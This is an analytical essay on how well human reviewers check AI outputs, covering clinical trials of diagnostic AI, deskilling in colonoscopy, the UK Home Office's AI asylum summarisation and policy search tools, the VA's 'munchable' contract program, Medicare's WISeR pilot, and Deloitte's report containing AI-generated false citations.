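Results from clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed some of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with their history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

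To see if the specialists had deferred to the chatbot, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used it from their notes on other patients. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

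This is good evidence that the specialists did not paste in the chatbot's text, but weaker evidence that they formed their own view, because a specialist can accept a diagnosis and write it up in her own words. The chatbot's report and the specialist's note agreed on the diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases that the team compared and openly disagreed in fewer than 6 per cent. In the rest, the specialist had recorded nothing to compare. The team planted no errors in the reports, so if the chatbot was usually right, specialists who deferred to it would have written much the same notes as those who judged independently. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses.

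Some apparent deference is coincidence, because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and listed possible diagnoses, but displayed them in only about half.

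When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't. So about 70 per cent of the agreement with wrong advice might have happened anyway, and chance could explain the rest ($p = 0.09$). Seeing the suggestions also made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis among the three they could submit (74.6 against 62.3 per cent). The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and the cases were deliberately difficult.

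The largest trial in real practice is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which did not involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the trial, in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by the standard two radiologists or with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. If they had often made errors of omission, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds. The rate was slightly lower with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), though chance could explain the difference. Automation bias therefore need not cancel out the benefit of AI, at least in a narrow task with well-tested software.

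### The case for removing the reviewer

If people often miss an AI system's errors and sometimes replace its correct answers with wrong ones, patients might do better without human review. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and colleagues argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA. They say AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that once it is consistently better, a human who steps in to correct it is likely to worsen its performance.

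The review formula shows what this argument requires. Leaving aside the cost of her time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if $ad>(1-a)f$, which can be rearranged as

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The fewer errors a system makes, the better its reviewer must be at telling wrong outputs from right ones. At an error rate of 10 per cent, she must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one if she is to correct more outputs than she spoils. At 2 per cent, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

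Automation bias lowers $d$, distrust of algorithms raises $f$, and the same doctors can show both. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. They also failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People with AI still usually did better than people without it, so the findings support giving AI to doctors as well as letting AI decide without them. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before language models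 became common at work.

In most newer comparisons, doctors using AI perform somewhere between doctors alone and AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools studies of how many fractures radiologists and software find.

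| Study and measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Fracture detection: share of fractures found | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 71% | 83% | about 88% |

(The last figure is an estimate, calculated from CORA's results on 192 of the questions.)

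Only Goh and colleagues' study shows the AI doing clearly better than doctors who had access to it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the difference between AI alone and clinicians with AI could be due to chance, and Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between their assistant alone and doctors using it. The fracture comparison includes only three studies of radiologists with AI. So on test cases, doctors seem to add little or no accuracy to a good system, but there is less evidence that they consistently reduce its accuracy. Most of these doctors were solving cases with AI available, which is a different job from checking finished AI decisions.

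How the doctor and the system work together probably matters too. Goh and colleagues gave physicians an ordinary chatbot and saw almost no gain, while Everett and colleagues used a system that explicitly compared the clinician's answers with the AI's and saw a gain of 7 to 10 points. In the second study, when the clinician gave her diagnoses before the AI, the AI's suggestions contained all three of them in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. An AI that has been given the doctor's answer may partly repeat it, so its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right.

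An organisation could instead collect the two judgments separately and combine them with a formula. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that combinations made this way reliably beat either people or AI alone. But this method requires a person to judge every case from scratch, which removes most of the saving.

### What a reviewer may still add

Critics of the JAMA essay reply that test scores are a poor guide to care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps such as choosing a test. He cites a recent randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. A report by the AMA and DiMe (the Digital Medicine Society) finds that good results do not consistently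 carry over to clinics, and that about 60 per cent of AI pilots never lead to sustained use.

This is a strong objection to removing doctors now, but it applies equally to the claim that reviewers make care safer. Ranji accepts this when he asks for real-world comparisons of patient outcomes. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

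Doctors have already given up case-by-case review for at least one narrow task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist checking its readings at the clinic. It detected the disease in 87 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those who did not, meeting targets the US regulator had set in advance. The software checks for one disease using one kind of image, so the trial is little evidence of how well software would assess a patient with chest pain and a long medical history.

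A doctor may also notice something unusual that the system has missed, such as a patient who looks much sicker than the notes suggest. Emanuel and colleagues accept that physicians still match or beat AI in some cases with atypical features. Cusacovich and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of cases and slightly reduced accuracy on the easiest. But a case can be hard for a family doctor and still be well described in medical journals. Doctors are more likely to help when the relevant fact is missing from the record, because the system cannot consider it.

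Reviewers are much worse at noticing that a system is performing badly overall. An independent check of a sepsis prediction model already in hospital use scored it 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that routine use had not revealed this poor performance. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can attribute each bad prediction to bad luck. To find the pattern, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients.

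The remaining argument for a reviewer is accountability. The AMA insists that physicians stay in the loop, and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who would be liable for autonomous AI's errors. Patients need someone to answer for bad decisions. But a doctor who has no time to check the outputs she approves mainly serves as someone to blame, and a hospital or vendor could accept liability without a doctor approving each output.

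### Deskilling after AI in colonoscopy

Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability after a system has taken over a task. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Their performance is measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. The software helps while it is switched on, raising the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a randomised trial of 685 patients that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites.

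Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when AI is switched off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

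If deskilling caused the 6-point fall, it would be serious, because doctors would be missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods could be responsible. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

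Another reason for doubt is that the examinations that did use AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, lower than the same centres achieved without AI before its introduction. AI normally raises the rate, so something besides lost skill had probably changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they might lose quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly treats the result as coming from a single uncontrolled study that cannot show how large or lasting the effect is.

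Clinicians can also learn from working with AI, as they seem to have done at Penda's clinics. They wrote down their own plans before seeing the tool's comments, whereas a doctor who waits for the system to flag something gets less practice at searching.

### How lost skill leads to more delegation

If deskilling does occur, it lowers $d$, because a less skilled reviewer will recognise fewer of the system's errors. In the earlier example, a wrong decision costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and the reviewer spoils 1 per cent of correct outputs. Suppose the system errs in 6 per cent of cases. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors saves £26.60 a case, which is more than the review costs, so the organisation keeps her. If her skill fades until she catches 40 per cent, she saves £14.60, which is less than the review costs, and the organisation has a reason to stop the reviews even though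 the system has not improved.

After that, staff get even less practice. Suppose they eventually catch only 20 per cent of errors, and an update then raises the system's error rate to 10 per cent. The original reviewer would have saved £51 a case, but the present staff would save only £11, which is still less than the review costs. The organisation would have delegated the decisions when the system was fairly good, and could not take them back cheaply when the system got worse. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in control rooms, where operators must take over in an emergency using skills they no longer practise.

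Nobody has measured this whole cycle in a hospital, and the speed at which $d$ falls in the example is invented. The cycle could stop early if doctors still get enough practice making their own judgements. A hospital could have them handle some cases without AI, or record their own answer before they see the system's, and track their unaided accuracy over time. These measures take time, and a hospital that has already cut its staff would find them hard to carry out.

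The problem may be greater for trainees. The endoscopists in Poland learned their skill before they had AI and might recover it with practice. A trainee who has always worked with the software has no earlier skill to recover, and her hospital has no earlier detection rate to compare with her current one.

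## AI in government decisions about individual people and contracts

Someone who claims asylum has to deal with a single authority and may never learn that it used AI, whereas a patient who doubts a doctor's advice can often ask another doctor. If the asylum decision is wrong, the claimant bears most of the loss. Governments therefore have weaker financial reasons than most organisations to check an AI system's work, and they often have a backlog of cases that gives them a strong reason to use one.

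### What the two asylum tools do

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's main interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. That caseworker may not have conducted the interview, so the summary can be the first account of the case they read.

The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat window where caseworkers can ask about a country, such as whether its police protect gay men. The tool finds and summarises the relevant passages from the Home Office's notes on that country. The Home Office says caseworkers must still open the full note.

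Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, reports that both tools run on GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024 and has since replaced it several times, so the tools' error rates are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. The Home Office finished rolling out the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In November 2025, Norris told Parliament that the summarisation tool would follow in the new year, and the Home Office rolled it out to all caseworkers from April 2026.

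### How an omission can settle a claim

A caseworker must decide whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would make them fear persecution, and does fear it. The caseworker must also decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the claimant would face persecution if they returned, without protection from it. English case law requires the caseworker to consider everything that could affect these decisions.

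In an invented example, a woman says halfway through a two-hour asylum interview that the man threatening her is a cousin of the local police chief. The AI summary records the threats but omits the family tie. The caseworker asks an AI search tool whether the police in her country act on such threats, learns that they generally do, and refuses her claim because she could have gone to them. Everything in the two AI outputs is accurate, but the omitted family tie explains why she could not rely on the police.

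Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion it commissioned from barristers, cites research on why language models leave such things out. The models tend to give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and too little to the middle. They may judge relevance differently from a person, and they have difficulty with what a speaker implies but doesn't state. They can also be less accurate about cultures that rarely appear in English-language writing, which is a particular problem in asylum work. Most of this research dates from 2024, but the model is from the same year.

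The claimant is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left something out. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that claimants can correct the transcript of their interview but do not see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as the responsible minister, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants it has used AI. A claimant who is refused can appeal and take the transcript to a tribunal, which may correct the mistake, but the claimant has to work out from the refusal letter that something was left out.

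### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried both tools between May and December 2024 and published its evaluation in April 2025. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

The Home Office measured a saving of 23 minutes per transcript. It also compared a sample of decisions by caseworkers who had summaries with a sample by caseworkers who did not, and about the same proportion passed its quality check in both groups. This is encouraging, but the faulty 9 per cent of summaries had been removed before caseworkers saw them, so the comparison does not show how such summaries would affect decisions.

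Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries. In a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in it. Only 26 people answered, so the 23 per cent represents six caseworkers. The Home Office later interviewed 11 caseworkers, and none thought a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because people who defer to a system often don't notice.

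The search tool saved more time, an average of 37 minutes a case, 25 of them in writing the decision. In a survey of 39 users, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5 per cent were not. It also has the advantage of giving references, which let a caseworker check an answer in a minute or two. Users said that it gave them enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries.

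The Home Office acknowledged that these results came from small pilots, that the offices taking part were not representative and that staff had reported their own timings. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before any full rollout and evaluating them fully afterwards.

### What the Home Office checked after the rollout

Open Rights Group spent six months using freedom of information requests and parliamentary questions to collect information about the rollout of the Home Office's AI asylum tools, and published its findings in October 2026. Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed a first assessment. The specialists then reassessed 56 summaries, and 30 of those failed again.

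If only those 30 count as failures, the rate is 15 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 20 per cent if the sample was random, which is still above the 9 per cent in the pilot. But the specialists may have used different standards the second time, so the tool has not necessarily got worse.

Open Rights Group's most quoted finding, that the 203 checks covered 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated in those months, probably understates the share checked. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and the finding relies on an estimate of about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 cases handled each month. The tool summarises one interview per claim, and the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 cases by November 2025, so it is unlikely to have produced 70,000 summaries in four months. If the true number was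 20,000, the specialists checked 1 per cent.

The 203 summaries are enough to show that faults are common, but not which claimants they affect most. If 1 claimant in 20 came from a particular country, the sample would include about ten summaries of their interviews, which is too few for the Home Office to tell whether the tool summarises those interviews unusually badly.

The checks can also miss important omissions. The specialists score each summary on five criteria, one of which is relevance, or whether it includes the most important facts from the interview. But the Home Office told a freedom of information requester that a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Illingworth points out that a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The summary that left out the police chief's cousin could therefore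 pass, so the true share of faulty summaries may be higher than 15 per cent.

Other checks seem unlikely to catch much of what the specialists miss. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Norris and Turley both cited a monthly check on whether caseworkers have read all the evidence, but that check does not cover the summary. Turley confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped.

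A Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers, not the tools, make decisions, and that the tools only help caseworkers find their way through interview records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department says that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. It has declined to commission an independent audit because it says the tools are still at an early stage, although every asylum caseworker already has them. The independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year.

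### How accurate an unchecked summary would have to be

Reading a transcript unaided takes specialists about 72 minutes, and a summary saves 23 of them. Specialists cannot check every summary for omissions without losing that saving, because they would have to read the transcript as well. The Home Office can accept the errors, reduce them or stop using the tool.

The choice depends on how often a faulty summary leads to a wrong decision. Suppose a caseworker's time costs £25 an hour, so that a summary saves about £9.60, and a wrong decision costs everyone affected by it £20,000. Both amounts are invented, and the second is low for a person sent back to face torture. Unchecked summaries are then worthwhile only if the failure rate stays below these limits:

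| Faulty summaries that lead to a wrong decision | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 300 | 14.4% |

At a failure rate of 15 per cent, the summaries are worth using only if fewer than about 1 in 310 faulty summaries leads to a wrong decision. That is possible if caseworkers read the whole transcript, because they would usually find whatever the summary left out. If they sometimes skim it, the present failure rate is much too high. The level of checking is therefore defensible only if caseworkers almost always read the whole transcript, as the minister says they do.

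Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, because the 23 minutes that ministers cite are minutes of reading the transcript. That goes a little too far, since someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping anything, and caseworkers in the pilot said they used the summary to orient themselves. But a reader who has an outline may pay less attention to details that don't seem to fit it.

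The Home Office could reduce the risk cheaply by sending the summary to the claimant or their lawyer along with the transcript. They know what the claimant said and have a strong reason to look for omissions, and the Home Office would not have to pay for their time. But it would have to wait for their replies, and many claimants would need the summary translated.

### Caseworkers with little time to read

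Conditions in asylum offices make careful reading harder. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports what the independent inspector found in 2025. In the year to May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. The Home Office had hurriedly recruited hundreds of decision-makers without testing whether they could analyse evidence. In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84 per cent said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2 per cent said quality.

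Decisions were often poor before caseworkers had the summaries. The Home Office wants at least 75 per cent of decisions to meet its satisfactory standard. By Tuckett's count, only 54 per cent did in the year to October 2025, and quality checkers rated 6 per cent as both unsatisfactory and probably wrong. A good summary might therefore help an inexperienced caseworker who would otherwise lose track of a 50-page transcript, though that caseworker is also the least likely to notice when a summary is bad.

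Inspectors also found evidence that caseworkers had inappropriately used Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions. Managers said they had dealt with those cases. In the survey, 38 decision-makers (15 per cent) reported using AI tools other than the two official ones in their interviews or decisions. Nobody had shown that these tools were reliable enough for asylum work, so staff most likely used them because they helped them meet their targets.

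If the Home Office withdrew the official tools, some caseworkers might paste transcripts into a chatbot instead, and nobody would check even 203 of the chatbot's summaries. This is a reason to improve the official tools before banning them, but it does not justify using them as they are now.

It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29 per cent longer. The tools may not be the cause, since the queue was shorter and offices may have lost experienced staff or started taking more care. But these figures make it hard to justify faulty summaries on the grounds that the tools speed up decisions.

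A wrong refusal can cost the government money, because it may have to house the claimant during an appeal. Caseworkers and their managers see little of that cost. After the Home Office changed its casework software, it could not send the decision-making offices data on the outcomes of their appeals, and it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without that data, an office cannot tell whether the summaries contributed to the refusals that a tribunal overturned.

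### Choosing which veterans' contracts to cancel

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, to review all its contracts within 30 days. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used OpenAI models to pick out contracts to cancel, which he called "munchable".

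The news organisation ProPublica obtained the program's code and prompts (the written instructions for the model). Its article *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* describes how the program worked. The program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which mostly contain general information. The prompts told the model to mark as munchable anything that did not directly support patient care, but did not explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. The model marked part of the VA's purchasing system as munchable.

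The model also invented facts, sometimes hugely inflating a contract's value. Lavingia had to use the older OpenAI models available through the VA, which ProPublica's experts thought could not handle such a complex task. He had no background in health care or government purchasing. He told ProPublica he was sure mistakes were made, and that they always are.

Spichak reports that the list of targets included more than 2,000 contracts and that the VA cancelled about 600. One cancelled contract was for gene sequencing devices used to develop cancer treatments. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancellations. According to ProPublica, they and other lawmakers said the VA had given them incomplete and inaccurate lists.

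Lavingia said that the VA ended no contract without human review. He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and other people decided which to cancel. According to the AI Incident Database, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz praised DOGE's work and said that contracting experts and senior staff review every contract several times before the department reduces or cancels it.

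The numbers partly support the VA. If all the cancelled contracts came from the list, staff kept about 70 per cent of those the program had marked, so they did not simply approve its choices. But this does not show that they were right to cancel the other 30 per cent. Some VA staff said they had very little time to argue for a contract, and one recalled having just a few hours. An earlier internal email had limited justifications for keeping a contract to 255 characters, about two short sentences. Other staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

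Officially, the program only recommended cancellations, but staff had to explain why the VA should keep a contract, so a contract on the list could be cancelled if nobody objected in time. That brings the arrangement closer to the fourth step of the ladder, where the system's choice takes effect unless a person stops it.

Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the US Treasury under President Obama, told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool for this". He was right about Lavingia's program, but his conclusion is too broad. A 2026 model could read whole contracts and would probably make up fewer values. Someone would still have to tell it what the law requires and what the hospitals depend on, but the people who knew this had 30 days to deal with 76,000 contracts. Apparently nobody had evidence that the program was accurate, so the deadline is a better explanation for why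 the VA used it.

### Medicare contractors that earn money from refusals

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring advance approval, or "prior authorisation". On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures that Medicare considers prone to overuse, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can either request approval in advance or have a contractor review the claim before Medicare pays.

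Six private technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards. A company cannot refuse a request until a human clinician has looked at it, and the company earns nothing from a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal. These safeguards protect patients more against wrong refusals than against wrong approvals, which is sensible when the main danger is going without treatment.

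The way CMS pays contractors works against this protection. When a contractor's review leads Medicare to refuse a claim, CMS pays the contractor part of what it would have spent on that claim. It calculates the amount by applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed.

Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and the contractor's share is 10 per cent, so that a denial earns it $200. If one in ten wrongly denied patients wins an appeal, a wrong denial still earns $180 on average. The loss $L$ in the review formula is usually a cost to the organisation, even if a small one, but this contractor's private loss from a wrong denial is minus $180 before the quality adjustment. Employing a clinician to find such denials would cost the contractor both wages and lost fees, so it would have no financial reason to do so if CMS did not require it.

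The adjustment for accuracy could reverse this incentive if it cost the contractor more than $180 for each wrong denial. To apply it properly, CMS would have to check unappealed denials for mistakes, because there is no appeal ruling when patients give up or pay for the treatment themselves.

The pilot's first months went badly. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported in June that doctors and patients found it "horrendous" and full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the official records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that the first 1,000 or so pages show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. According to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, the lawsuit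 revealed 5,944 denials and a delay of 83 days, which is a long wait for a pain injection whether or not it is approved. The number of denials alone does not show how many were wrong, or what share of requests the contractors refused.

CMS noticed some of these problems early. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned, and demanded that they fix them. This suggests that CMS has supervised its contractors more closely than the Home Office has supervised its summaries. The public learned about the letters only in October, through the lawsuit.

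The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15 per cent relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data cover all patients, not only those on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may well have been larger.

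Federal officials want to reduce fraud and contain costs, and they can reasonably call this a success, because doctors often perform these procedures on patients who gain little from them. But the study counts procedures, so it does not show how many of the injections that patients went without would have helped them. It also does not show what AI contributed, since a slow and tedious approval process run entirely by people would discourage doctors from requesting approval too.

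The savings may be small for Medicare as a whole. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use most of these services. Most of the spending is on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, and it has grown largely because their prices rose. The pilot could also end early. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that a determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has made repeal possible.

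### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments harmed people with automated decisions long before they had language models. Under the "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's government averaged welfare recipients' annual income over the year and demanded money back from people whose earnings had varied between fortnights. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and has since agreed to pay more than A$500 million in compensation on top of refunds. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated more than 26,000 parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It often demanded tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes, and it chose whom to investigate partly by using a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation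 has cost billions of euros. Both failures lasted for years because the authorities ignored warnings and made people prove their innocence. Australian officials did not appeal when tribunals ruled against them, which kept the scheme's legality from being tested in higher courts, and Dutch courts accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until 2019.

Some of these causes would also apply to language models. An authority that loses little from its mistakes will be slow to look for them. People can't challenge what they don't know about, and asylum claimants don't know what is in the summary of their interview. In all these systems, the person affected has to start the correction, by appealing or finding old payslips, and the people with the least money and education are the least likely to manage it.

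Robodebt's errors had a different technical cause from a language model's. Robodebt applied one wrong rule to everybody, and anyone who knew the rule could show with simple arithmetic that it produced false debts. A language model has no such rule to check. It may leave the crucial fact out of one summary and include it in the next, so a lawyer who exposes a mistake in one case has proved little about the others. However, a language model can read a letter explaining that someone worked only from March to June, which is information that Robodebt ignored.

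Australia removed most of the human checking that used to come before a debt notice, while the Home Office, the VA and CMS all say that a person makes or reviews the decision. Human involvement should prevent some errors, but it can make the remaining ones harder to trace, because a refusal signed by a caseworker who relied on a bad AI summary looks like any other.

The difference would matter most when a government tried to make amends. Australia could identify the people it owed money because it knew which debts it had calculated from averaged income. If the Home Office found that its summaries had been leaving out important facts, it would have to compare each summary with its transcript, then work out whether the caseworker had read the omitted facts in the transcript.

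## Reports and regulations drafted with AI by consultancies and officials

An asylum caseworker who relies on an AI summary decides one person's claim, but a consultant or official who drafts a report or regulation with AI can affect everyone the policy covers. The draft normally goes to someone more senior, who signs it without having done the reasoning behind it. Ministers have always signed papers that junior staff wrote, but someone used to have to read the evidence and think about it before writing the paper. With a language model, an organisation can produce the paper without anyone doing that.

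### Why a draft decides so much

Suppose a health minister asks how to reduce missed hospital appointments, and an official has a language model write the briefing. The draft cites four studies, offers a choice between text-message reminders and fines, and recommends reminders. The model has selected those four studies from what may be 200 on the subject. The options it offers address patients who forget or don't care, but not those who can't afford the bus fare. Its recommendation also sets a default, because the minister will probably choose reminders unless somebody argues for something else.

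The official may correct a figure and cut a paragraph, but nothing on the page will prompt her to think of bus fares. If she had written the briefing herself, she might have come across the problem while reading the studies.

An official can use a model to draft a briefing without delegating the judgement to it. If she has read the evidence, settled on a recommendation and told the model what to argue, it has only saved her some typing. But the briefing could look the same if the model had chosen the recommendation, so the minister can't tell from reading it how much of the reasoning was the official's.

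### Deloitte's review of Australia's benefit penalties

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. Under the framework, an IT system automatically imposes penalties, such as paused benefits, on jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department paid A$440,000 for independent advice on whether the system worked as intended and followed the law, a sensitive question after Robodebt.

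Deloitte delivered a 237-page report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The book does not exist, and Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, count a dozen references to two non-existent works by Crawford and two to a non-existent work by a Swedish professor.

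The report also contained an invented quotation from Amato v Commonwealth, a leading Robodebt case, about who has to prove that a welfare debt exists. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's list of the problems. Deloitte misspelled the judge's name and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs. In three places, it also cited Amato using the citation for an unrelated migration case.

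Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. With the employment department's agreement, Deloitte's staff had used a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's code. Later, while preparing the report for publication, they used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the draft citations in a list of sources. Deloitte traced the errors to these tools. Its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

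Whoever shortens an account of a court case has to decide what the case established, which is legal work. The team probably didn't think it was handing over any judgement, because the task seemed like tidying up.

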